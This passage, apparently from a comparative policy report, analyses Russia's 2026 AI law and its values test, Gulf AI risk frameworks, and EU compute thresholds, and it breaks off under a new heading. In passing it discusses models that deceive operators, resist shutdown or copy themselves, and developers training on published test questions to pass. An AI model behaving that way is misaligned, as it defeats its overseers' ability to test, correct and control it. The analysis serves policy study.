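www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth* (2026) reports that the government left copyright, liability, data centres and cross-border models for later rules. The law did settle one copyright question. Developers of sovereign and national models may train on any work that is freely accessible to the public, without the author's permission. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assumes that they will not have to pay for it either. In this conflict between individual authors and the domestic AI industry, legislators chose the industry.

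The most prominent objection to the March draft came from the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, a body of legal experts. Denuo reports that the council found that the draft conflicted with the Civil Code and threatened the foundations of copyright. Dmitry Kuteynikov and Lyubov Popovets, in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (2026), describe heavy criticism from lawyers, businesses and even organisations linked to the government. Several interest groups appeared to have written separate parts of the draft. It would have given officials wide new powers without solving the industry's legal problems.

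Most of these critics did not object to citizens' rights. BGP Litigation warned that restoring a human alternative would be costly for companies that had automated customer service, and other businesses may have made the same point in private. But legislators also removed provisions that served the state, including the register of models approved by the security services, so they seem to have dropped the citizens' rights as part of abandoning a badly written general law. In July, the law firm Firm.One (2026) still listed the March draft among the bills that officials were working on, so some of those rights may return.

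Individuals also lost less than the table suggests. Article 16 of Russia's personal data law already prohibits decisions that affect someone's rights if they rely solely on automated processing, unless the person consents in writing. A job applicant rejected by a chatbot alone can therefore still use that law. BGP Litigation considered the March draft noticeably weaker because it offered only notice and a right to appeal. However, an employer could probably avoid Article 16 by having a manager approve the chatbot's list, and in that case the draft's ban on discriminatory features would have been useful.

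### What the law requires

The law has 13 articles and covers large foundation models, which must have at least 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), serve as a basis for other software and perform many different tasks. The parameter count is a crude measure of size, whereas the EU relies mainly on the computation used in training. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples. The threshold would exclude a small program built only to score CVs, even if it discriminated against thousands of people.

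According to Firm.One's summary, the explanatory note for the July law lists faster development first, technological independence second, and the security of the individual, society and the state third, followed by better government and an innovative economy. In March, security had come before sovereignty, and the new order matches the change in the duties. The State Duma (2026) announced the law as a way to prioritise the development of Russian AI.

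Developers of sovereign and national models have three duties concerning *bezopasnost*: to take organisational and technical measures to secure the model, to set rules for its use, updating and decommissioning, and to keep technical documents from which others can assess its *bezopasnost*. Lawyers disagree about what the last duty means. Denuo takes it to concern information security, which would mean mainly protection against hackers. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) describes it as documentation that shows whether the model is "safe to use", which could include dangerous advice to users. The Russian wording that Firm.One reproduces supports the broader reading, but later regulations could narrow the duty.

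These duties do not apply to developers who never seek either status, so a Russian company could release a far more capable model than its competitors and have no security duties under this law. Companies that do seek a status risk little by breaking the rules, because the authorities have not yet set specific penalties, according to SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). For now, the government's main sanction is to withhold its support.

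The law takes effect in stages:

- **1 September 2026:** the general provisions, including the division of powers between state bodies.
- **1 March 2027:** the rules on sovereign and national models, their developers' duties, the optional labels and the government's power to reserve certain uses for those models.
- **1 September 2032:** the end of a transition period for systems that were already using other models on 1 March 2027. Until then their owners can keep those models even in reserved areas, as long as they process and store the data in Russia.

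### Sovereign models with Chinese parts

A sovereign or national model must come from a company in which the Russian state or Russian citizens without a second nationality control more than half of the votes. The model must use Russian-owned data centres inside Russia to answer users' requests and store data. The authorities must also confirm that it conforms to Russian law and traditional values. Denuo points out that a foreign partner could still hold a minority stake.

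The developer of a sovereign model must control every stage of its development and be able to repeat the whole process, including the training. A national model may contain foreign components, including entire foreign models, if their makers published them under an open licence.

Much of the Russian industry needs that concession. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro with the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba. T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS also built their models on versions of Qwen. Sber, the state-controlled savings bank, trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers say the design is modelled on China's DeepSeek. The chips are also foreign. Some are Chinese, and others are Western chips bought before export controls or smuggled in through third countries. The Russian models place well outside the top ten in Russian-language rankings.

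In November 2026 Putin warned that Russia must not end up in a position where people abroad "press a button" and everything stops working (Kommersant, 2026). He recalled foreign partners who had left and put Russian companies in difficulty, and added that covert use of a program in someone else's interests would be no less dangerous.

Open Chinese models reduce the risk of a sudden cut-off, but they leave Russia dependent on Chinese companies. Once Yandex has downloaded Qwen's weights, Alibaba cannot switch them off. But Russian engineers would find it hard to rule out a hidden weakness in a model they did not train, and they will need Chinese companies to publish the next version. The rule on data centres covers the building's ownership and location, but not the origin of its chips. The national status therefore protects Russia better from a sudden withdrawal of service than from falling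 behind.

### The values test

The law lets the government decide how to check whether a model conforms to Russian law and traditional values. The values are the seventeen listed in a presidential decree of November 2022. They begin with life, dignity, and human rights and freedoms, and also include patriotism, service to the Fatherland, strong families and collectivism. The decree also names the United States and other "unfriendly" countries among the threats to these values.

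The values on the list can conflict, so the list alone does not determine whom a test based on it would protect. Suppose an examiner asks the model what a conscript who objects to a war should do. An answer that puts individual rights first may differ from one that puts service to the Fatherland first, and the decree supports both. The people who write the reference answers will have to decide which value takes priority.

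Officials discussed the test with industry representatives in July and August 2026. Kuteynikov and Popovets, citing the newspaper Vedomosti, report that the Ministry of Digital Development was drafting the procedure with the FSB and FSTEC. Developers would disclose a model's architecture and filters, and accredited laboratories would question the model and try to bypass its safeguards. The ministry would make the final decision. Officials planned to turn the 2022 decree into a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, with help from the industry.

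The plan had changed by 30 November, when TV Rain (2026), an independent Russian broadcaster, found a draft government resolution on the official portal. It gives the work to a single examiner, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, which belongs to the Russian Academy of Sciences. The procedure is as follows:

1. A developer that wants either status discloses the model's architecture and number of parameters, and confirms that its servers are in Russia.
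2. The developer gives the institute unlimited access to the model's programming interface, so that examiners can send it as many questions as they like.
3. The institute compares the model's answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as graders.

The federal budget pays for the examination. The ministry wants the resolution to take effect on 1 March 2027, together with the statuses, but in early December 2026 it was still a draft.

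The institute would publish the test questions and update them no more than once a year. This would make the Russian test easier to prepare for than the Chinese one, which is updated monthly. A Russian developer could train a model on the published questions and pass without changing how the model answers other questions. But publication would also let outsiders see which answers the state counts as harmful, and so whom the test protects.

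The test is voluntary. BFM.ru (2026) reported in August that a positive result would open the way to state support, including public contracts. But from March 2027 the government can reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models, and a company that wants that business will have to pass. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the government's newspaper, reported that officials intended to introduce such models first in important critical infrastructure. The test seems badly suited to that purpose, because a model that helps run a power grid will rarely have to answer questions about family life, and its operators would learn more from a test of how often it makes mistakes.

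The test also does not cover much of the danger officials cite to justify it. Putin argued in November that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests them to millions of users and shapes their minds. ChatGPT and DeepSeek do not have to take the test, because their owners are not seeking Russian statuses, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko confirm that the law does not prohibit people from using foreign models. A national model built on Qwen must take it, although Qwen's makers may already have trained Qwen to meet Chinese requirements on political content. The test can correct Russian products, but it would protect Russian users from foreign influence only if they gave up foreign chatbots.

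### Control by whom

"Control" in recent Russian policy usually means control by Russia. In the same November speech, Putin called on Russia to set its own standards for the safety, quality and behaviour of Russian foundation models (Vesti, 2026). Standards for behaviour could include tests for deception or resistance to shutdown, but the reason Putin gave was the influence of foreign values.

According to Firm.One, the law's definition of AI includes the ability to improve its own functions and to look for solutions without a fixed algorithm. The law attaches no duty to self-improvement. The March draft's duty to suspend a dangerous system would have applied to one that resisted its operators, if the operators recognised the threat. The closest remaining provision requires sovereign and national developers to write rules for decommissioning their models. A company could meet this requirement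 by describing an orderly shutdown, without testing whether the model would resist it.

Russia could add such requirements without a new law, because the government still has much left to regulate under this one and the president approves the national strategy. Izvestia (2026) reports that in November Putin proposed updating the strategy for the period to 2036.

### Has Russia securitised AI?

Political scientists use the term "securitisation", developed by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues, for leaders presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify measures they could not otherwise defend. Critics who apply the term to Russian AI policy argue that officials treat AI mainly as a question of state security, and so give the security services and state companies control over matters that courts, consumers or independent scientists would handle elsewhere.

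Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* makes the argument bluntly, describing the July law as part of Russia's effort to use AI to impose state ideology and propaganda. The organisation has an obvious interest in the subject because Russia has invaded its country. Its claim about propaganda also goes beyond what the law can establish, since the test questions do not yet exist.

The government's dealings with the security services and the industry provide better evidence. The FSB and FSTEC were involved in the March draft and then in the values test. Firm.One describes proposed amendments that would make developing, selling or introducing AI a "strategic" activity, so foreign investors would need government approval even for some companies that only use AI in their products. Kuteynikov and Popovets note that all four leading developers, Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS, depend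 on state licences, contracts and goodwill. Government-approved investors bought Yandex, and T-Bank also changed hands under pressure. These companies would find it hard to refuse a request from the authorities, whatever the law requires.

The law itself is weaker evidence. It mostly offers benefits that companies can choose to take up, sets no specific penalties, allows foreign models and gives existing users until 2032 to adapt. Emergency measures against a threat to survival would normally be stricter. Legislators also dropped some of the March draft's strongest security provisions, which they would have had little reason to do if security were their only concern.

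Defenders of the law can explain its lenience by the state of the industry. Russian developers are few, lag behind foreign competitors and rely on foreign chips and models, so requiring European-style safety assessments from them could leave Russia with even fewer models of its own. Paschenko criticised the March draft but thought Russia mainly needed favourable conditions and legal certainty as it adopted domestic AI. On this view, the government is acting as any country with a weak industry might, and the talk of sovereignty is mostly industrial policy.

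That explains the subsidies and the free use of copyrighted works better than it explains the values test. Testing a model's answers about patriotism takes up engineers' time without making the model more capable. The ownership rules may also discourage foreign investors whose money the industry needs. Kuteynikov and Popovets conclude that the law does less to manage AI's risks than to support and control the developers of large models, which fits both the subsidies and the test.

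Dependence on imports is also a poor reason to neglect safety. A Russian company that downloads and modifies a powerful Chinese model may remove the original developer's safeguards. The modified model could be dangerous even though no Russian company had the chips to train it from scratch. Requiring companies to test modified models for dangerous abilities would cost them much less than training a model, and the law already treats companies that modify a large model as developers.

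## How Saudi Arabia, the UAE and their neighbours define risk

The Gulf monarchies hope AI will help replace their oil income. Their governments write about it mostly in strategies, ethical guidelines and draft policies. Saudi Arabia has no general AI law. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) relies mainly on a national strategy, a charter of principles and the rules of particular regulators. In both countries, the laws that bind AI companies are mostly older ones on personal data, cybercrime and finance.

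A government with such plans might see slow adoption as the main risk of AI, along with any scandal that frightens investors away. It would then be protecting the economy, or more exactly its own targets for the economy. The region's strategies support this reading, but the documents that define risk fit it less well because they mostly list harm to people. The reading also does not explain the cybercrime laws, which protect the state.

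### Vision 2030 and the push to adopt AI

Vision 2030, launched in 2016, is Saudi Arabia's plan to depend less on oil. The cabinet named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, and Zawya's *Saudi Arabia designates 2026 as the Year of AI* reports that companies in the sector have secured about $9.1 billion in funding. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, leads the national AI strategy. It also writes the country's ethical guidance on AI and enforces its data protection law, so the same body promotes and regulates AI.

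SDAIA has set up an index to measure government bodies' progress with AI, and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia launches AI readiness index to accelerate government tech transformation* (2025) cites a projection that AI will add $235.2 billion to the economy. In June 2026 the authority published a draft AI-First Policy for public bodies. According to the Saudi news site Akhbaar24 (2026), the policy aims to increase adoption, raise productivity and improve services within a framework for responsible use. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) reports that a separate policy, published the same month, lets the government earn money from its data through licensed products but prohibits selling the raw data.

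A target for wider AI use shows what a government wants, but not what it counts as a harm, since the EU also wants wider use. The economy is the protected party when a document treats delay as a harm and makes somebody responsible for preventing it. The AI-First Policy comes closest to this, because a manager who held back a chatbot for another six months of testing could be accused of ignoring the policy.

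Private companies receive only encouragement. In July 2026 Saudi Arabia's Communications, Space and Technology Commission (2026), which regulates telecoms and cloud computing, published a guide to adopting AI that describes AI as reshaping productivity, costs and competitive position. The commission calls the guide non-binding and leaves companies responsible for obeying existing laws.

### Which Saudi documents are binding

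*AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the international law firm CMS, finds no AI-specific law in the kingdom and no formal process to make one. Several websites, apparently machine-written, describe a Saudi "AI Basic Act", but that is the name of a South Korean law that took effect in January 2026, which may be how the mistake began.

The draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025, which the government has not enacted, has also caused confusion about whether it regulates AI systems. CMS points out that it does not, although Yates's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* introduces it as a draft law on artificial intelligence, meant to make the kingdom a hub for developing AI systems. The law would create "data embassies", which are data centres on Saudi soil where foreign governments and companies could keep data under their own countries' laws. A foreign government that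 distrusted Saudi courts could then use Saudi computing power without submitting its data to them. No other Saudi text is so directly about investors' trust.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law | Statute with fines | Individuals |
| Anti-Cyber Crime Law | Statute with prison terms | The state, public morals and privacy |
| AI Ethics Principles | Guidance | Individuals |
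| National AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance | Individuals, organisations and society |
| Responsible AI Policy | Draft, intended to be binding | Individuals, going by its stated aims |
| AI-First Policy | Draft | The economy and public services |
| Global AI Hub Law | Draft | Foreign owners of data, and the economy |

### Four tiers in the ethics principles

SDAIA completed the first version of its AI Ethics Principles in September 2023. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* lists their purposes, starting with support for the kingdom's vision and national strategies on AI. Limiting harm and protecting people's privacy come later. But the part of the principles that grades risk is about people. As Lexis' *Saudi Arabia* (2023) describes them, there are four tiers:

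- **Little or no risk.** SDAIA places no restrictions on these systems, provided they are ethically compliant.
- **Limited risk.** The ethics principles apply.
- **High risk.** The system must also pass conformity assessments before and after launch and meet any relevant legal requirements.
- **Unacceptable risk.** SDAIA does not allow systems that harm people's safety, livelihood and rights.

A note of the same name from GCC BDI, an institute for company directors in the Gulf, gives the exploitation of children and danger to life as examples of the top tier. No tier refers to state security or growth. The word "livelihood" helps the applicants whom the hiring chatbot marks down, since losing a job offer affects their livelihood. A literal reader could even put the chatbot in the banned tier, although SDAIA probably had more serious harms in mind.

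Lawyers describe the legal force of the principles differently. Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law Saudi Arabia* calls the 2023 version the kingdom's first AI legal framework. Morrison Foerster's *Saudi Arabia* refers to SDAIA as the enforcement authority and says that organisations adopting the principles have to nominate people for various ethics roles. CMS treats the principles as non-binding unless another enforceable law applies. CMS is probably right, because a company that ignored them could be fined only if it also broke the data law or some other statute. SDAIA seems to be getting stricter, since GCC BDI notes that the newer version no longer lets organisations ask for an exception.

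### Scoring a chatbot on the Saudi risk matrix

The National AI Risk Management Framework, published in April 2026, tells organisations how to grade AI risks themselves. It covers every public and private organisation in the kingdom but binds none of them. Ismail (2026), in *SDAIA launches 'National AI Risk Management Framework'*, lists four stages, while the law firm Gowling WLG counts five because it separates identifying a risk from assessing it. The organisation does the following:

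1. **Describe the system.** Staff record its purpose, users, inputs and outputs, how much it does without a person, and where human checks are compulsory.
2. **Identify and assess the risks.** They sort the risks into seven categories and score each one for likelihood and impact.
3. **Treat them.** They can change or stop the system, add safeguards, pass some of the risk to an insurer or supplier, or accept what remains. Someone then formally decides whether to approve, limit or stop the system.
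4. **Monitor and review.** They watch for errors and changes in performance, investigate incidents and reassess when the data, the model or the law changes.

To get the score, staff rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 4 and multiply them:

| Chance in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) | Catastrophic (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
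| Unlikely, 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Likely, 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
| Near-certain, 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

Suppose the hiring chatbot handles 10,000 applications a year and treats 2% of them unfairly. Some unfair rejections are then near-certain, which gives a likelihood of 4. The impact is harder to rate, and the framework leaves that choice to the organisation that wants to use the chatbot. SDAIA tells organisations to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how sensitive the decision is and how quickly they can put it right. An employer might choose "medium", because applicants can apply elsewhere and engineers can correct the fault, and the chatbot would score 8, or high risk. The employer could also lower the score to 4 by calling the harm "low". A lawyer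 for the applicants could answer that the framework counts the loss of basic rights as catastrophic, which would raise the score to 16.

The framework considers harm at three levels. Harm to individuals covers their rights, safety and economic opportunities. Harm to organisations covers disrupted operations, lost money, damaged reputations and trouble with regulators. The third level is harm to society and the environment, including supply chains and natural resources. National security is not a separate level, unlike in Kazakhstan's scale, and neither is economic growth. If the chatbot repeated a banned slogan, the harm would most obviously be classed as the company's trouble with regulators.

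The method does not count slow adoption as a harm. An organisation that cancels a useful AI project may lose money, but the method starts from a system that somebody intends to use, so no one has to score the loss from not using it. This omission is the best evidence against the view that economic targets are what the framework protects. Gowling WLG describes the framework as resting on the idea that good governance lets large-scale investment in AI go ahead safely. Investment is therefore part of the reason for the framework, but its scale mostly measures harm to people and organisations.

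#### Catastrophes on a four-point scale

SDAIA calls the matrix's top impact rating, 4, "catastrophic", but the rating also covers events much smaller than mass death or the breakdown of a society. It includes threats to public safety, the loss of basic rights and large leaks of sensitive data. A leak of a hospital's patient records and a pandemic that someone started with a model's help could therefore both be rated 4.

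Multiplying likelihood by impact makes the problem worse, because the worst possible harm scores only four times as high as a low one. A 0.9% chance each year of a pandemic would score 1 × 4 = 4, which is medium risk. A near-certain minor nuisance, such as a weekly mistake in the minutes of meetings, would also score 4 × 1 = 4. SDAIA's worked example is an office assistant that helps civil servants draft reports from non-sensitive information, and all eight of its risks come out as medium. To reach the red square, a risk must have a catastrophic impact and at least a 50% chance of happening within the year.

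Many organisations use matrices like this, and the flaw does little harm when the worst outcome is a data leak. The framework's definition of risk is also better than its formula, because it includes uncertainty about how a model behaves as well as likelihood and severity. SDAIA warns that large models can develop unexpected abilities. But the matrix has no score for uncertainty. Staff estimate likelihood partly from whether similar problems have happened before, so an unprecedented danger will tend to get the lowest rating. An organisation can still stop any system it thinks too dangerous, whatever the score.

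The Saudi framework lists loss of human control alongside over-reliance on AI, under human-machine interaction. Its seven categories match the seven headings of the MIT AI Risk Repository almost exactly. The equivalent MIT entry covers people gradually handing their decisions to machines, while AI that pursues its own goals comes under system safety. The Saudi phrase therefore probably refers to people who stop thinking for themselves, not to a model that resists being switched off. The Saudi safety category includes systems that do things they were not meant to do, which could cover such a model if an assessor thought of it.

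At a UNESCO forum in Riyadh in September 2026, SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, Abdulrahman Al-Habib, said that humans are more dangerous than AI because people build the technology and decide how to use it, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). On this view the remedy is responsible use, which is reasonable for fraud or biased hiring but gives an organisation little reason to test whether a model would deceive its operators.

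### The draft Responsible AI Policy

A draft that SDAIA opened for comment in April 2026 would give the authority real powers. It covers government bodies, companies, non-profit organisations and individuals, and again has four tiers, now called critical, high, limited and minimal. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* sets out the main provisions:

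- No one could release a critical-risk system.
- A developer could not release a high-risk system until SDAIA had accredited its safety report and the results of its technical safety tests.
- SDAIA would publish a register of AI systems by risk level and respond to reports of incidents.
- It could order the suspension of critical and high-risk systems and take action against providers that broke the rules.
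- Compliance would become compulsory first for large companies and for organisations in high-risk sectors.

Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) adds that some systems would need registration, and that companies would receive ethics labels based on their level of compliance. The consultancy does not regard the draft as an AI-specific law, although the effect on a company waiting for accreditation would be much the same.

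If SDAIA adopts these powers unchanged, Saudi Arabia will have a stricter check before release than the EU has for most high-risk systems, whose providers usually assess themselves. Officials could also stop a dangerous system before it hurt anyone. But the ban and the tests apply at release, so a developer that kept a dangerous model in its laboratory might avoid them. The powers' effect also depends on which systems SDAIA classes as critical. If it copies the ethics principles, the top tier will contain systems that exploit children or endanger lives, and a model that could escape its operators' control may not be on the register.

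In September the OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026) still listed the draft as "proposed or under development", though it marked the policy as binding. According to the entry, the policy aims to manage bias, privacy violations and misuse while supporting economic growth. The government expects it to raise adoption, and will measure results through surveys and assessments of organisations' AI maturity. The entry also mentions compliance rates, but not the number of people harmed. A regulator who must report progress by these measures has some reason to approve systems quickly.

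### Complaints and punishments in Saudi Arabia

In Saudi Arabia, individuals get their strongest protection from the Personal Data Protection Law, which dates from 2021 and has been fully enforced since September 2024. People can ask what data an organisation holds about them, complain to SDAIA, and sue for compensation. When a company relies on someone's consent to make a fully automated decision, the implementing regulations require that consent to be explicit. A job applicant rejected by a chatbot could use this rule against the chatbot's owner, unless a manager had looked over the list of candidates first.

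Fines reach 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million) and can double for a repeat offence. The law imposes them only on private persons and companies, and leaves public bodies to discipline their own staff. Individuals in Saudi Arabia, as in China, are therefore better protected from companies than from ministries. CMS confirms that SDAIA enforces mainly through this law, so for now the punishable offence is usually misuse of personal data, whether or not AI was involved.

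The Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 sets much harsher penalties. Under Article 6, anyone who produces or transmits material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy can go to prison for up to five years. Saudi courts have used this law alongside counter-terrorism law against online critics of the government. In 2022 an appeal court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison over posts on Twitter. Later rulings cut the sentence, and al-Shehab left prison in 2025.

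No ethical guideline on AI mentions cases like this, but developers in the kingdom presumably know of them. They have a stronger reason to stop a chatbot from insulting the monarchy than to check whether it treats foreign applicants fairly, even though only unfair treatment appears in SDAIA's tiers.

Cybersecurity rules are also becoming stricter. In July 2026 the National Cybersecurity Authority consulted on guidelines for securing AI systems and, separately, on a scale of penalties for cybersecurity violations (NCA 2026). The guidelines would help protect models from theft, which matters for catastrophic risk, but they are not aimed at models that misbehave on their own.

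### The UAE

The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 is mostly a plan for growth. Its eight objectives include building the country's reputation as a destination for AI, using AI in industries where the UAE already has an advantage, attracting talent and becoming a place where companies test new systems. Governance and effective regulation come last. The government estimated that AI could add up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) to the economy. The strategy is perhaps the clearest Gulf example of treating economic targets as the thing to protect, because it presents regulation as one more condition for success.

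The UAE's 2024 AI charter sets out twelve principles, beginning with the relationship between people and machines and including safety, bias, privacy, transparency and human oversight. *AI Ethics*, an earlier guide from the government's AI office (MOCAI), covers similar topics and includes a promise to "give AI systems human values and make them beneficial to society". Nobody can complain to an authority that a company has broken either document, and neither contains a penalty.

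The region's most explicit statement on loss of control of AI came in the principles that Smart Dubai, the emirate's digital office, published in 2019. They call for governance of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems as capable as people or much more so. They say that such systems should serve humanity as a whole, and that anyone developing AI that repeatedly improves itself should disclose it and control it tightly. On paper, this protects humanity as a whole, but the principles are voluntary, and a city office could not have enforced them on developers abroad. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have also signed non-binding international statements on AI safety.

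Binding rules in the UAE depend on where a company is based and what it does. The federal data protection law of 2021 lets people object to automated decisions that seriously affect them, but it exempts government bodies that handle personal data, as well as data held by security and judicial authorities. Companies did not have to comply until the government issued detailed regulations, and it had not done so by late 2025. The UAE created a federal authority for AI and data in June 2026. Finishing those regulations would help people such as rejected job applicants more than another charter would.

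Firms in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own courts, have had stricter rules since 2023. They must tell people when an autonomous system processes their personal data, and if they use such systems for high-risk processing, they have extra duties, including appointing a responsible officer. These protections for individuals are legally binding, but only within the zone.

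In its guidance, the UAE's central bank reportedly expects financial firms to be able to shut down their AI systems. The bank licenses these firms, so they will take its guidance more seriously than a charter. The bank presumably wants to protect customers and financial stability from faulty credit or trading systems. A working off switch is also one of the simplest safeguards against loss of control, though a weak one against a capable model that has copied itself elsewhere. The guidance does not cover the laboratories where companies train such models.

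As in Saudi Arabia, criminal law in the UAE protects the state. The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law makes it an offence to create or alter a bot to spread false news in the country, punishable by up to two years in prison. In September 2025 the UAE Media Council also declared that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval breaks its content standards. A company can face punishment for an unauthorised AI video of a ruler, even a flattering one, while breaching the federal charter's principle on bias carries no penalty.

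### Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and Kuwait

Qatar's central bank issued an AI guideline in 2024 that requires licensed firms to get the bank's approval before launching a high-risk AI system. The requirement resembles the check before release in the Saudi draft, but it is already in force and covers only finance. A bank that wanted to use the hiring chatbot would at least have to decide whether it was high-risk.

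Bahrain's 2018 data protection law gives people a right to object to decisions based solely on automated processing, including decisions about their work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. This right would be more useful to someone the chatbot rejected than any ethics principle in the region. In 2024, members of Bahrain's upper house also proposed a separate AI law with fines and prison terms.

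Oman has a data protection law and a general policy on the ethical use of AI. Both repeat protections found in the larger states. Kuwait relies on privacy rules from its telecoms regulator, so a company outside telecoms may have no equivalent duties.

### Does risk mean slow adoption?

The economic reading is right about these governments' priorities. The Saudi and Emirati governments have set numerical targets and deadlines for growth and appointed senior officials to deliver it, while most of their ethics documents are optional. SDAIA has to promote AI adoption and also decide which systems are too dangerous to adopt. The AI Hub Law would exempt foreign customers' data from Saudi law, which suggests that the government worries more about investors' view of its legal system than about changing that system for its residents.

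The opposite reading rests on the content of the risk documents. SDAIA's tiers and its matrix grade harm to people and organisations, and neither treats a missed growth target as a harm. The data law carries fines large enough to matter to a medium-sized company. More importantly, the draft Responsible AI Policy would make developers wait for safety tests before releasing high-risk systems, and a government that saw delay as the main danger would be unlikely to propose that. DGA Group expects binding rules to replace the non-binding ones eventually. China has already made this change for labels and companion chatbots, though so far only for harms that were visible and easy to regulate.

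The two readings can both be true if protecting people is a way to protect growth. Companies and foreign governments will not buy AI services from a country where chatbots leak data or mistreat customers, so the authorities have a commercial reason to prevent this. This protection is real but likely to be uneven. It will be strongest against failures that would embarrass the country in front of investors, and weaker for a migrant worker whose job application a chatbot quietly marks down. It gives no protection to a critic whom the police track with AI, since investors have rarely made ending such surveillance a condition of doing business.

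Catastrophic risk does not fit easily into this commercial logic either. Investors would care about a disaster, but a country that mostly buys or hosts other people's models may assume that the developer has dealt with the danger. That assumption is becoming less safe as the Gulf states build large data centres and train their own models. If SDAIA keeps the ban on releasing critical systems and the tests for high-risk ones in the final Responsible AI Policy, and uses them to delay a product that Vision 2030 needs, the economic reading will be much harder to defend.

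## How each framework would handle three severe cases

The table gives the answers to the seven questions for the EU, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, as the rules stood in early December 2026. Saudi Arabia represents the Gulf because it has the region's most detailed risk scale.

| Question | EU | China | Russia | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal force | Binding Act, voluntary code for models | Binding rules on public services, guidance on weapons and loss of control | Binding law, but its duties begin in March 2027 | Guidance and drafts, plus binding data and cybercrime laws |
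| 2. Purpose clause | Internal market, then health, safety and rights | AI development, then security and the public interest, then citizens' rights | Faster development, then independence, then security | National AI strategy, then limiting harm to people |
| 3. Scale of risk | Probability and severity, with ten banned practices at the top | 31 content risks in the filing test, five grades in the guidance | None | Likelihood times impact, from 1 to 16 |
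| 4. Trigger | Type of use, or a model's capabilities and training compute | A service offered to the public | 1 billion parameters, plus a special status for most duties | Any AI system, but only as guidance |
| 5. Exemptions | Military, national security, research before release | Anything not offered to the public | Special rules possible for the state | No data-law fines for public bodies |
| 6. Reports, complaints, halts | AI Office and national authorities | Internet regulator and other ministries | No AI-specific channel | SDAIA for data complaints, halts only in a draft |
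| 7. Tests and penalties | Companies' own evaluations, fines up to 7% of turnover | At least 2,000 test questions, suspension of the service | Voluntary values test, no specific penalties yet | No compulsory test, fines for data misuse, prison for online offences |

A duty's trigger and exemptions matter most in a severe case, because the size of the fine makes no difference if the duty never applied to the dangerous system.

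### Which models each framework reaches

The EU and Russia both measure the model, but in different units. Russia counts parameters. The EU counts the arithmetic operations that computers carry out in training, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a rule of thumb for estimating them:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

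A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

A model with 1 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²² operations. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

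| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | EU | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | Probably outside | Inside |
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Probably outside | Inside |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | General-purpose | Outside |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Inside |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk | Inside |

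The models with 3.8 billion and 600 million parameters are real, though the Commission did not name them when it examined them. The Russian law covers the larger model, and the EU's rules cover the smaller one because it was trained on about eleven times as much text. If the 70-billion-parameter model were trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and its provider would have to assess the risk of losing control of it.

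Russia's threshold covers almost every general model that companies use, since Denuo says the models now used in business have at least 3 billion parameters. But coverage has few consequences. *Что изменит новый российский закон об ИИ* (2026), an article on a Russian Linux users' forum, points out that people can run a model privately without registering it or getting a permit.

China's filing requirement does not depend on a model's size. A company that built the 1-billion model into a popular public chatbot would have to file it and pass the test, while a company that kept the 400-billion model for its own staff would not. The Saudi matrix depends on what an organisation does with a model, so a smaller model can again be treated more strictly than a larger one. An employer using the smallest model to reject job applicants could reach a score of 8, which is high risk, while a ministry using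 the largest to draft routine reports would probably stay at medium.

#### Where the estimate fails

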